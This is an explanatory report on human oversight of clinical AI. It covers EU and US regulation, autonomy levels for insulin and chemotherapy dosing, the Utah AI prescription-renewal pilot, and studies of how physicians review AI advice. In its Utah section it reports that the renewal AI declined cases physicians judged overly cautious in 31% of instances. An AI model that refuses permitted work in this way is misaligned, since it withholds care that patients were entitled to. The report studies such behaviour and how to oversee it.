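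Many devices will stay outside the rules for longer, because a manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a sepsis system in 2030 that does not have to meet Article 14 because the first unit was sold in 2027. However, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. That deadline would apply to systems intended for public hospitals wherever those hospitals count as public authorities.

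The rules may also change again before they apply. Manufacturers complain that they will have to satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's existing medical device law. According to MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, the European Parliament wanted to fold the AI requirements into the device law, but the Council, which represents the member states, kept the two sets of requirements in parallel. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* contrasts this with machinery, which was exempted from direct application of the Act. For medical devices, the Commission may only limit particular AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection.

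In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a larger change, a reform of the device law that would also move medical devices to another part of the AI Act's annex. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, would then no longer apply to devices unless the Commission adopted a further act to apply them. Health Action International's *Medical AI at risk* objects that medical AI would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the safeguards that give the label its meaning. The objection is especially serious for oversight because device law mostly regulates manufacturers, while Article 26 specifies whom hospitals must put in charge.

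### When the FDA treats decision support as a device

US law starts from a different question, which is whether the FDA needs to examine the software at all. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from instruments such as a heart monitor.
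- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional, not a patient, with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The fourth condition lets the clinician do checking that the regulator would otherwise do. An oncologist who can see which facts and which guideline led to a recommendation can catch a mistake herself, so the FDA has less reason to test the software first. If she sees only the recommendation, she has to trust it, and someone should have tested the software before she used it.

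The FDA's current guidance, issued in January 2026, replaced a stricter version from 2022. In it, the FDA asks developers to explain in plain language what the software is for, what data it uses, how it reaches a recommendation and how well it performed in validation. Software for urgent decisions generally does not qualify for the exclusion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The main relaxation is that the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation instead of several options, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

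Whether software meets the condition depends on what it is intended to enable, not on what the clinician actually does. The product does not become a device because a doctor with forty patients never opens the explanation. Article 14 has the same weakness, since it requires only that the overseer be "enabled" to do the five things.

Software that fails any of the four conditions usually needs FDA review. Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues describe three routes in *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*: clearance for devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, "De Novo" classification for new devices of low to moderate risk, and premarket approval for the riskiest devices. All three concern the product, and none requires a hospital to appoint a trained overseer with authority to refuse, whereas Article 26 does. The practice of medicine is largely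 a matter for the states.

### Laws that say who decides

Italy has the broadest rule. Article 7 of Law 132 of 2025, in force since October 2025, treats AI in healthcare as support for prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy, without affecting the decision, which "is always left to" members of the medical profession (*che è sempre rimessa agli esercenti la professione medica*). Patients also have a right to know that AI is in use. The law gives physicians the authority to decide but does not require that they have the time or information to do so.

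Illinois regulates a narrower field in more detail. Its 2025 law on AI in psychotherapy prohibits licensed professionals from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions. It also sets a human-in-the-loop rule for treatment plans, which professionals may not let AI produce "without review and approval by the licensed professional".

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers and the companies that review claims for them. Under the Act, an AI tool may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed health professional may judge medical necessity. The Act does not govern how a patient's own doctor uses AI.

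Texas and France regulate clinicians' use of AI without explicitly reserving the decision to the clinician. A 2025 Texas law allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations if they act within their licence, tell the patient and review all records created with AI. France's 2021 bioethics law requires professionals who decide to use a machine-learning device to make sure the patient knows about it, and requires the device's designers to make its workings explainable to users. Explainability gives French doctors a basis for rejecting the device's output, which the Italian rule alone does not.

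### A chemotherapy dose under both sets of rules

Suppose an oncologist is about to give carboplatin, a common chemotherapy drug, to a 66-year-old man. Too much can destroy his bone marrow, and too little may leave the cancer under-treated. Because the kidneys clear the drug, doctors usually calculate the dose with the Calvert formula:

dose in mg = target exposure × (kidney filtration rate + 25)

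With a target exposure of 5 and a filtration rate of 60 millilitres a minute, the dose is 5 × 85 = 425 mg. An AI system recommends 340 mg, which is 20% less.

In the United States, whether the software is a device depends on how it reached its number. If it only applied the formula to a lower target exposure from a published guideline and showed its inputs, the oncologist could repeat the calculation in a minute, and the software would probably not be a device. If a neural network trained on earlier patients produced "340 mg" with no explanation, she could not review the basis for the dose, and the software would be a device. If the network also analysed a CT scan to estimate the man's muscle mass, the software would be a device even with a full explanation of its output, because it processed a medical image.

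The hard case is a network that shows which facts led to the reduction, such as low platelet counts and a bad reaction to an earlier cycle. The developer could argue that this lets the oncologist review the recommendation, but she may still be unable to tell why those facts justify a cut of 20% and not 10%. The relaxation for single recommendations may not help either, since different oncologists could reasonably defend 425, 380 or 340 mg. A cautious developer would show a range of doses with the evidence for each, or go to the FDA.

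In the EU, a good explanation does not take the software out of regulation. Device law classifies software by the harm that a wrong decision could cause, and a wrong chemotherapy dose can kill. An independent body would therefore have to certify the network, which would also make it high-risk under the AI Act. (A program that only applies the Calvert formula is still a medical device, but probably not AI as the Act defines it.)

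From August 2028, the manufacturer of a newly launched network would have to state its accuracy and the circumstances that reduce it, such as poor kidney function. The oncologist would have to be able to tell what the 340 mg dose already accounts for, or she might reduce it again for the same low platelet count. She would also have to be able to prescribe 425 mg instead. If the software controlled an infusion pump, she would need a way to stop it safely. The hospital would have to assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, perhaps the oncologist and a specialist pharmacist.

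If the same network went on sale in March 2027 and its design never changed significantly, these AI Act duties might never apply, although device law would. Under Italian law, the decision would still belong to a physician. In both the EU and the United States, the oncologist could comply with every rule by glancing at "340 mg" and signing.

### Oversight when decisions take seconds

The oncologist has time to do the calculation herself, but surgeons often must decide within seconds. A 2026 commentary in *JAMA Surgery* criticises regulators for ignoring this time pressure. According to Singer's *Who Should Govern Surgical AI?* (2026), a reply from the Cato Institute, the commentary finds both the FDA's framework and the EU AI Act largely abstract, with neither clearly defining what "human oversight" means in an operating room.

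Article 14 is unclear about how a surgeon must be able to stop a robot. Singer describes a Johns Hopkins University system that in 2025 clipped and cut the duct and artery of gallbladders in pig organs outside the body. Suppose a similar robot is operating on a patient, and the surgeon sees it close a clip on what may be the wrong duct. Under point (e), she must be able to stop it "in a safe state". But it is not obvious whether that means holding the clip closed, releasing it or withdrawing the instrument, and the answer may differ from one step to the next. The Act also gives no figure for how quickly she must be able to react, or how much warning the robot must give before it cuts.

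In a draft white paper on digital surgery for a society of American surgeons, Guzman and her co-authors explain that a doctor can often catch a wrong diagnosis before it does harm, but guidance during an operation leads to irreversible actions with no time to cross-check. They therefore propose stricter testing beforehand, with the most demanding FDA routes and randomised trials for systems that can start an irreversible action by themselves.

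This is sensible, but it does not settle what the surgeon has to do. Guzman and colleagues put "semi-autonomous instruments that require human oversight" in their moderate-risk class and "autonomous or semi-autonomous surgical systems" in their high-risk class. The difference between the classes seems to depend partly on a term that neither their draft nor the Act defines.

US law takes account of time by denying the decision-support exclusion to software for urgent decisions, but this only makes the software subject to FDA oversight. To determine whether a surgeon was really supervising a robot, an inspector would still need measurements, such as the number of seconds between a warning and a cut.

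### Whether surgeons should write the rules

The *JAMA Surgery* commentary proposes that surgeons lead the writing of these rules. It describes their involvement as "scattered, leaving a consequential governance gap" (quoted in Congdon, 2026, *AI in the OR*). Many surgical societies have no permanent representative who deals with regulators, while technology companies and hospital administrators are always present. The commentary warns that if surgeons stay away, engineers, administrators and regulators will write the rules. This could place liability on the wrong people, make training uneven and erode surgical skill.

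Surgeons have begun some of this work. *Governance Framework for Safe and Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Surgery* (Hassan, Coert and colleagues, 2026) presents a 19-item framework developed through a modified Delphi process, in which a panel of experts works towards agreement over several rounds. The framework covers AI decision support but not robots that carry out steps themselves.

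Jeffrey Singer, a surgeon who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts much of the diagnosis but rejects the remedy. He agrees that companies with a constant presence can capture a regulator, but thinks surgeons would do the same in their own interest. He cites evidence from other parts of US health policy. Laws that restrict what nurse practitioners may do have limited competition with physicians, often with little sign of better results for patients. Laws that require official permission for new facilities have let existing hospitals keep out rivals.

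Singer would prefer to have no central gatekeeper. Patients would choose whether to accept AI-assisted surgery, manufacturers would have to disclose what their systems can and cannot do, and independent bodies would compare the systems but could not block them. He argues that liability should "follow control, not tradition," so manufacturers would be liable for defects and clinicians for the decisions they control.

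His worry about professional self-interest is reasonable, since a rule written only by surgeons might require a surgeon's presence for tasks that a nurse could supervise just as well. But his alternative depends on the missing definition. If liability follows control, a court has to decide whether a surgeon who had a second and a half to stop a robot was in control of it. Patients cannot settle this by choosing, because they are under anaesthetic during the operation, and disclosure beforehand helps them only if "supervised by a surgeon" means the same thing in every hospital.

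Surgeons are best placed to say how long it takes to recognise the wrong duct and what counts as a safe stop at each step of an operation. Regulators could ask them, test their answers in simulations with nurses and engineers, and still decide for themselves who may supervise.

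## Deciding which clinical tasks an AI system may carry out

Regulators decide whether a company may sell an AI system, but the hospital must still decide what the system may do on its wards. Staff make this decision before any patient is involved, as the first act of human command. They specify which clinical decision the system will be used for and in which patients, test it locally, name someone to monitor it, set its level of autonomy, and write down when they will reduce that autonomy or stop using the system.

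Insulin is a useful drug to illustrate these steps because it is common and dosing errors can be dangerous. Too little leaves a patient's blood glucose high, and too much can make her lose consciousness within hours. Suppose a hospital is considering software for long-acting insulin, which many patients with diabetes inject once a day.

### Defining the task, testing the system and naming a monitor

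"Managing diabetes" is too broad a task to delegate. Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, advise hospitals to split a workflow into separate tasks and judge each one by its clinical risk, how easily a person can verify the output, how urgent it is, and how much it depends on a physician's knowledge of the context. For insulin, the tasks might include summarising yesterday's glucose readings, working out today's dose and ordering it. The hospital may well delegate the summary to the AI system but have a clinician order the dose.

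The hospital also has to specify which patients the AI system may be used for. A cautious hospital might start with adults who have type 2 diabetes, are on one of two medical wards and are eating normally. It might exclude pregnant women, people with failing kidneys and anyone taking steroids, because their need for insulin can change quickly.

The hospital can test the software by running it for some weeks without showing its doses to anyone on the ward. Specialists can then review each of these doses alongside the one the doctor prescribed, without knowing which is which, and say whether either was unsafe. This is better than only comparing the two doses, since the doctor may have been wrong. The specialists should count dangerous errors separately, because the difference between 22 and 24 units hardly matters, but giving 220 units instead of 22 could kill the patient.

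Someone then has to monitor the system once it is in use. In *To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable*, Justice (2025) reports that the American Medical Association advises health systems to establish executive accountability first. For the insulin software, the chief medical officer might answer for the decision to use it, while a diabetes specialist checks the results each week and the senior nurse on each shift has the power to switch it off. *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, a diagram from the American Medical Informatics Association, lists user behaviour among the things to monitor, so the specialist should check both the doses and how long doctors spend on each one.

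### Five levels of autonomy, from A0 to A4

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level scale for software that supports clinical decisions. The table applies the scale to a hypothetical patient who takes 20 units of insulin a day and whose glucose is too high.

| Level | What the system does | With insulin |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Supplies information | Shows her glucose readings beside the hospital's insulin guideline |
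| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends an action | Suggests 22 units, and the doctor writes the order herself |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that a person must approve | Fills in an order for 22 units, which goes nowhere until the doctor signs it |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits, without approval for each case | Orders 22 units itself, because the hospital allows changes of up to 10% a day, and calls a doctor for anything larger |
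| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and adapts what it does | Runs her insulin for months, revising doses and targets as her kidneys, weight and diet change |

A level applies to a particular task and action in a particular workflow, so one product can operate at several levels. The hospital might let the software lower a dose by itself (A3) but require a signature before it raises one (A2).

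The system prepares executable orders at A2 but not at A1. At A1, the doctor reads "22 units", opens a blank order, picks the right insulin and types the dose. This is slow and she may mistype, but it gives her time to remember that the patient is fasting for an operation. At A2, the order is already complete, which removes typing errors but makes it easier to approve the dose without thinking about it.

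Liu and Liu therefore require explicit, informed, case-specific authorization before the system releases the order. An order that goes through unless somebody objects has no explicit approval. A doctor who signs forty orders with one click has not approved any of them specifically, and if she has not seen the glucose readings, her approval is not informed. A ward that uses these common shortcuts does not meet the requirements of A2, even if it is officially at that level.

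A system moves from A2 to A3 when it starts to act without "contemporaneous, case-specific authorization". A doctor who approved the dosing rules last month has delegated this morning's dose rather than reviewed it, because her approval was not contemporaneous. Approving an insulin pump's dose limits in advance is also delegation. The antibiotic order with a fifteen-minute cancellation window belongs at A3 too, since it goes ahead if the doctor does nothing.

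Other writers make a similar distinction. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* distinguishes drafting a set of orders for approval from placing an order. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* grades systems mainly by how much authority people have delegated to them, regardless of capability, so software that can plan a month of treatment still has little authority if a clinician must approve each step.

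However, the level does not show how dangerous a task is. In a second paper, *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (2026), Liu and Liu argue that when AI controls a physical action, its authority should depend on both its competence and how far people can recover from its failures. They ask whether staff can detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse or compensate for it, and limit its consequences. A pump that gives tiny doses of fast-acting insulin does fairly well on these criteria because a sensor can detect falling glucose, the pump can stop, and a cap on the hourly dose limits the damage. Staff cannot remove a large injection of long-acting insulin, which keeps working for about a day, but they can treat its effects with glucose. An A3 pump could therefore be safer than A3 ordering of long-acting insulin.

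The earlier scheme by Pan and colleagues is stricter. The most restrictive of its four tiers, tier 0, covers tasks that a hospital should never delegate, such as chemotherapy dosing and treatment selection. Its criteria include time-critical consequences and potentially irreversible harm, which would seem to rule out insulin pumps that adjust doses by themselves. Patients have used such pumps for years, though most run conventional control algorithms rather than machine learning. Judging each action by its recoverability works better for these pumps than banning the whole category.

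Liu and Liu say that more autonomy is optional and that A1 or A2 may remain the right level. Their scale is a proposal, and they call for independent evaluation of whether people would classify the same system the same way. One committee could count a hurried signature as authorization, while another could decide that the system was acting alone.

### Writing down what the system may do, and why

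For nurses and pharmacists, a scope of practice sets out which tasks they may perform. Liu and Liu adapt the idea into an "automation scope of practice", a record of what a system may do and under what operating conditions. For the insulin software, it might read:

- **Patients:** adults with type 2 diabetes on wards 3 and 4 who are eating normally.
- **Allowed without approval:** a change of up to 10% in the daily dose, once a day.
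- **Needs a doctor's approval:** any larger change, or any change after a glucose reading below 4 mmol/L.
- **Not allowed:** starting or stopping insulin, or switching to another type.
- **Conditions:** a glucose reading from the past four hours and a kidney test from the past two days.

An "autonomy safety case" justifies what the scope of practice permits an AI system to do. Engineers write safety cases for railways and nuclear plants to argue, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. In Liu and Liu's version, the hospital links the authority it gives a system to evidence from that deployment and to the remaining risks.

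Suppose the hospital claims that the software can safely change doses by 10% on wards 3 and 4. Its evidence might be that specialists judged 2 of 1,000 doses in the silent test unsafe. One remaining risk is that the software can't detect when a patient has skipped breakfast, so a nurse has to check that the patient has eaten before giving the injection. If a surgeon later asks to use the software on ward 7, where patients often fast, the committee can see at once that neither the evidence nor the safeguard was designed for those patients.

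A safety case gives the hospital a way to resist pressure to grant an AI system more autonomy. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) recommends replacing the question "Is the system intelligent enough?" with more practical ones, including what evidence would justify the next level of action and which errors are disproportionately dangerous.

### Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease

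Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a disease called diabetic retinopathy. It can eventually cause blindness, so patients need regular eye checks, which many miss. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, the first device to give a screening result for the disease without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software analyses the images. If it detects more than mild disease, the patient should see an eye specialist. If the result is negative, she should return in a year. She is also sent to a specialist if the photographs are still too poor to read after another attempt.

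This is A3 for one narrow task. The device cannot prescribe treatment. The FDA authorised it for adults aged 22 or over who have not previously been diagnosed with diabetic eye disease, and warned against using it in pregnancy, when the disease can progress fast. The clinic is in command of whether to use the device and for whom, and the specialist decides what happens after a referral.

In the trial behind the FDA's decision, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The system detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and cleared about 91% of those without it. If 100 of every 1,000 patients screened had the disease, the system would refer 87 of them and miss 13, and would also refer about 84 patients who did not have it.

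A specialist sees the 84 healthy patients and corrects the error, but nobody examines the 13, who go home with a negative result. This is tolerable mainly because the disease usually develops slowly and patients return in a year. A clinic that cannot get patients to return therefore has a much weaker case for using the device.

The benefit of autonomous screening depends on how many patients would otherwise go unchecked. In a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes, Wolf and colleagues (2024) found that everyone offered autonomous screening at their diabetes clinic completed an eye exam within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist in the usual way. Without the device, many patients would never have seen the human examiner that critics might compare it with.

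### The Utah prescription-renewal pilot

Utah is testing a broader delegation. Since January 2026, its residents have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI service from Doctronic under a 12-month agreement (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a patient picks one of about 190 medicines, answers some questions and pays $4. The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page states that the AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but cannot start a medicine, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The list of medicines excludes injectable drugs, including insulin.

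In the first of the plan's three phases, physicians review every renewal before the pharmacy receives it (A2). Accounts of the move to A3 differ. Nonalgorithmic describes review of the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before they reach the pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterwards, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes checks on 10% of cases in the second phase and random sampling in the third. The pilot was still in its first phase in August, so the results published by then describe an AI system with a physician in the loop.

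Utah's AI system for renewing prescriptions is supposed to pass uncertain cases to a physician, and Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) reports that pharmacists can refer any renewal to one. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed stricter rules for riskier drugs. Before renewing the blood thinner apixaban, for example, the system would ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures, and would refer the renewal to a physician if the patient answered "yes" to any of them. The patient would also have to see a physician after about 90 days. The memorandum also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, from the pilot.

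These rules depend on the data available to the system. As Jaiswal and colleagues wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The system can check which prescriptions a pharmacy has filled, but the pharmacy record contains no blood tests, blood pressure readings or doctors' notes.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replies that ordinary renewals often rest on little more information. Doctors covering for colleagues approve refill requests in batches, and Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill from their own records. But the office concedes that missing information matters most in long-term disease, which the pilot covers. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records but not require it, partly because the pilot's drug list already excludes drugs that need routine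 laboratory monitoring. That argument is hard to reconcile with the office's own proposal to require current laboratory results before the system renews apixaban.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic decide how the pilot runs, and the office can modify or cancel it. The office could not authorize the pilot without the agreement of the agency that regulates the profession, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Outside physicians and pharmacists also reviewed the list of medicines. But Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that none of the five AI specialists on the board overseeing the pilot was a doctor, and that the head of the state's medical licensing board had learned of the launch from the news.

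The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for immediate suspension of the pilot, warning that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians raised a related objection in a letter to the board's chair, writing that a refill request may be a chance to notice a worsening condition. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied to the board that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The state kept the pilot running and later set up a joint working group with the board.

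Fierce Healthcare reports that over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Doctronic also cites 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians thought so. The company's own physicians judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so their agreement is weak evidence about patients whose missing blood test would have changed the answer. When the AI declined to renew, physicians considered it overly cautious 31% of the time, and the company said it could tune the system to approve more. That would improve access, but it would also change the system the physicians had been testing.

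The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained later figures, relayed by Nonalgorithmic, that cover 2,317 requests from January to September. The AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI over safety. If the physicians reviewed only the renewals the AI completed, this happened in more than 2% of the reviewed cases. Doctronic reports no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the data for the state.

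*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the state's delegation to AI had expanded to pilots with Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had signed on. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, law professor Michelle Mello considers most of Doctronic's medicines low-risk but warns of "scope creep", in which approval of one use soon leads to a much larger role for AI than anyone planned. A written scope of practice offers some protection if each new drug or patient group needs its own safety case.

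### How much can staff review?

Utah's plan to move from reviewing everything to reviewing only a sample raises a problem that any busy hospital will face. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose a system produces 300 outputs a day and each takes 2 minutes to review properly. Reviewing them all would take 10 hours. A clinician with 2 hours could review 60.

If each output has a 1% chance of being wrong, the system makes about 3 errors a day. The chance that a random 60 contains at least one is:

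1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.45

The clinician will therefore see at least one error on about 45% of days, and on the other 55% everything she checks will be correct. On average, she sees 0.6 of the day's 3 errors, and the other 2.4 reach patients unchecked.

A hospital can limit the system's role by giving it fewer cases or by letting it act alone on only some of them. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose that AI act alone on a defined subset of cases and support clinicians on the rest. Suppose the hospital can identify 60 difficult cases a day, on which the system has an error rate of 4%, leaving 240 routine cases with a rate of 0.25%. The system still makes an average of 3 errors a day, but 2.4 of them are now among the 60 cases that the clinician reviews.

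The table compares these options on the assumption that a clinician without AI needs 5 minutes per case, or 25 hours for 300 cases.

| Arrangement | Clinician time per day | AI errors a clinician sees | AI errors nobody sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 300 | 10 hours | 3 | 0 |
| Review a random 60 | 2 hours | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Review the 60 difficult cases | 2 hours | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Give the AI only 60 ordinary cases and review them all | 22 hours | 0.6 | 0 |

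Full review still saves 15 hours compared with working without AI, so a hospital that calls it impractical may mean that it has already committed the saved time to other uses. Giving the AI only 60 cases is safe but saves little, because staff must do the other 240 themselves. Reviewing just the difficult cases looks best only if the hospital can reliably identify them. If it misidentifies them, errors will be among the cases nobody checks, so it should also review a sample of the routine ones.

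All these figures are based on the optimistic assumption that the clinician recognises every error she sees. They also give all errors equal weight. Missing 2.4 errors a day might be acceptable for appointment reminders but not for insulin doses.

Random sampling is much better at measuring a system than at protecting individual patients. At a 1% error rate, the clinician who reviews 420 outputs over a seven-day week has about a 98.5% chance of seeing at least one error. Low volume removes that advantage. If Utah had checked 10% of the fewer than 600 renewals that the AI completed by September, it would have reviewed fewer than 60 and had at most a 45% chance of seeing an error over nine months, at the same error rate. Even 250 reviews with no serious errors, the threshold Nonalgorithmic gives for a group of medicines, are compatible with a true rate as high as about 1.2% at the 95% confidence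 level.

### When to downgrade or stop the system

The hospital should set its stop criteria before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away bad results. In Utah, according to News From The States, the state may modify or cancel the pilot if it does not meet safety benchmarks. A hospital should turn such benchmarks into numbers and attach an action to each. Liu and Liu suggest three kinds of action, which are to withhold a single action, downgrade the system or suspend it. For the insulin software at A3, illustrative criteria might be:

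| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| A patient's latest glucose reading is more than four hours old | Withhold the change and ask a doctor |
| Reviewers find nine or more wrong doses in a week's sample of 420 | Downgrade from A3 to A2 |
| Patients over 80 have twice as many episodes of low glucose as other patients | Remove them from the scope until the hospital finds out why |
| The manufacturer changes the dosing model | Return to A2 until the software passes the local test again |
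| The software sends an order for the wrong patient | Suspend it at once |

The threshold of nine errors a week is a compromise between slow detection and false alarms. At an error rate of 1%, the clinician would expect about four errors a week and would see nine or more by chance in roughly 3% of weeks. If the rate rose to 3%, she would see at least nine in almost 90% of weeks. A threshold of five would detect the increase sooner, but it would also be reached in about 40% of weeks when the rate was still 1%, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

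*ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed governance framework for clinical AI, would make the downgrade automatic through a "circuit breaker" that trips when results cross a threshold. This is useful because a committee that meets monthly could leave a failing system running for weeks. The framework would also grant autonomy separately for each task, version of the care pathway and hospital unit. A problem on one ward would then not have to stop the system's use on another, and a new version of a pathway would need its own approval even if the old one had produced good results.

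A task should sometimes move to a stricter tier even when the system is performing well overall. Pan and colleagues would do this when a patient becomes unstable or her data are incomplete.

A downgrade also needs staff. If software making 300 decisions a day drops from A3 to A2, the hospital needs 10 hours of review and has only 2. The hospital should therefore decide in advance who will do the extra work, or switch to something that needs less review, such as a standard insulin protocol that the nurses already know.

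## Reviewing an AI recommendation for diagnosis or treatment

A clinician who has the knowledge, time, authority and practical means to refuse an AI recommendation still needs a good way to work through a case. In a careful review, she forms her own view, reads the output and its basis, compares the output with her view, resolves any disagreement, decides with the patient, and records the reason for the decision. The order matters because a recommendation is hard to ignore once she has seen it.

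Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe a hypothetical case that shows what each step involves. A 75-year-old patient arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast pulse. A CT scan shows a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, in a small artery. Untreated, the condition can kill as many as 30% of patients, and the usual treatment is an anticoagulant, a drug that stops clots from growing. But this clot is small, and the drug could do serious harm because the patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. Guidelines leave the choice to the physician. An imaginary AI system called PE-TER, which performs about as well as human clinicians, recommends a full dose. Dr. Parker, an experienced physician, would withhold the drug and monitor the patient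 closely.

### Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer

The usual advice is for Dr. Parker to examine the patient and settle on a provisional plan before she opens PE-TER's recommendation. If she sees "full dose" first, she may adjust too little from it, which psychologists call anchoring. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that cognitive forcing designs, which make people think before they accept an answer, can reduce overreliance on AI. They also expected people to like these designs less because they take more effort.

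Patients also seem to prefer that physicians make an independent assessment before looking at the AI's output. In the second of two experiments with written scenarios, *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician followed this order.

The evidence that deciding first leads to better decisions is weaker. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 US physicians work through written cases with a system built on GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnoses first and scored 85% on average. The other group wrote its own answers first and scored 82%, up from 75% before it consulted the AI. The trial was too small to reliably detect a 3-point difference, but the group that saw the AI's diagnoses first did about 9 points better on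 the final diagnosis and next steps. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite earlier research that similarly found diagnostic software helped physicians more when its suggestions came before they had formed a hypothesis.

These results mostly show what happens when the advice is good. The AI in the Everett trial scored 87% by itself, so physicians had little wrong advice to resist. Deciding before seeing the advice is meant to protect against wrong advice, and it added only about a minute per case.

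A physician who decides first should also keep her answer from the AI until it has produced its own. Everett and colleagues compared samples of 29 cases from each group. The AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received her answers, and in 3% when it had not. Her answers sometimes influenced the AI's output even though the researchers had told it to disregard them. Dr. Parker should therefore enter the facts of the case and leave out "I think we should just monitor".

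### The heart-sound experiment

A November 2026 experiment, published in *npj Digital Medicine* as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested deciding first with an AI whose reliability fell in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. The researchers asked 48 physicians to classify heart sounds with the AI's help. In the last block of cases, they also deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues. Neely (2026) summarises the design and results in *A human in the loop is not a control*.

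The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 6 of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 37.5% said so.

One group formed its own view before seeing the AI's answer. According to Neely, this did not improve performance, and in the last block the group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. With so few participants, part of that gap could be due to chance, but the result does not support the idea that deciding first protects against a failing system. Deciding first may not have helped because heart sounds are hard to classify, and a physician who is unsure of her first impression has little basis for rejecting the AI's answer.

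The AI was wrong in every case in the last block, so the physicians' accuracy of 58% means that they answered correctly despite its advice more than half of the time. Many therefore rejected individual answers without concluding that the system had failed. This is dangerous in a hospital, because a physician who thinks she has seen one odd case will not ask anyone to switch the system off. The researchers suggest that the organisation monitor the system, since it can see patterns across thousands of decisions.

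The experiment tested a single skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the researchers call their findings initial evidence. The AI also failed much more abruptly than most real systems do, but a slower decline would probably be harder to notice.

### Reading the output and its basis

Before the patient arrives, Dr. Parker should know what data PE-TER uses, how often it is wrong and which patients its developers tested it on. After she sees the recommendation, she should check that it concerns the right patient and uses current results, and then look for what it leaves out. For example, PE-TER may have relied mainly on the CT scan without considering how well the patient looks.

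The clinician also has to judge the reasons the system gives, which can mislead her. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions, then saw CORA's answers and sources. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

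The sources strongly influenced physicians whether CORA was right or wrong. When CORA was right and the physician was wrong, the physician switched to its answer in 77% of cases if at least one source seemed to support it, and in 34% if none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician was right, the physician gave up the correct answer in 15 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support CORA, and in 2 of 25 if none did.

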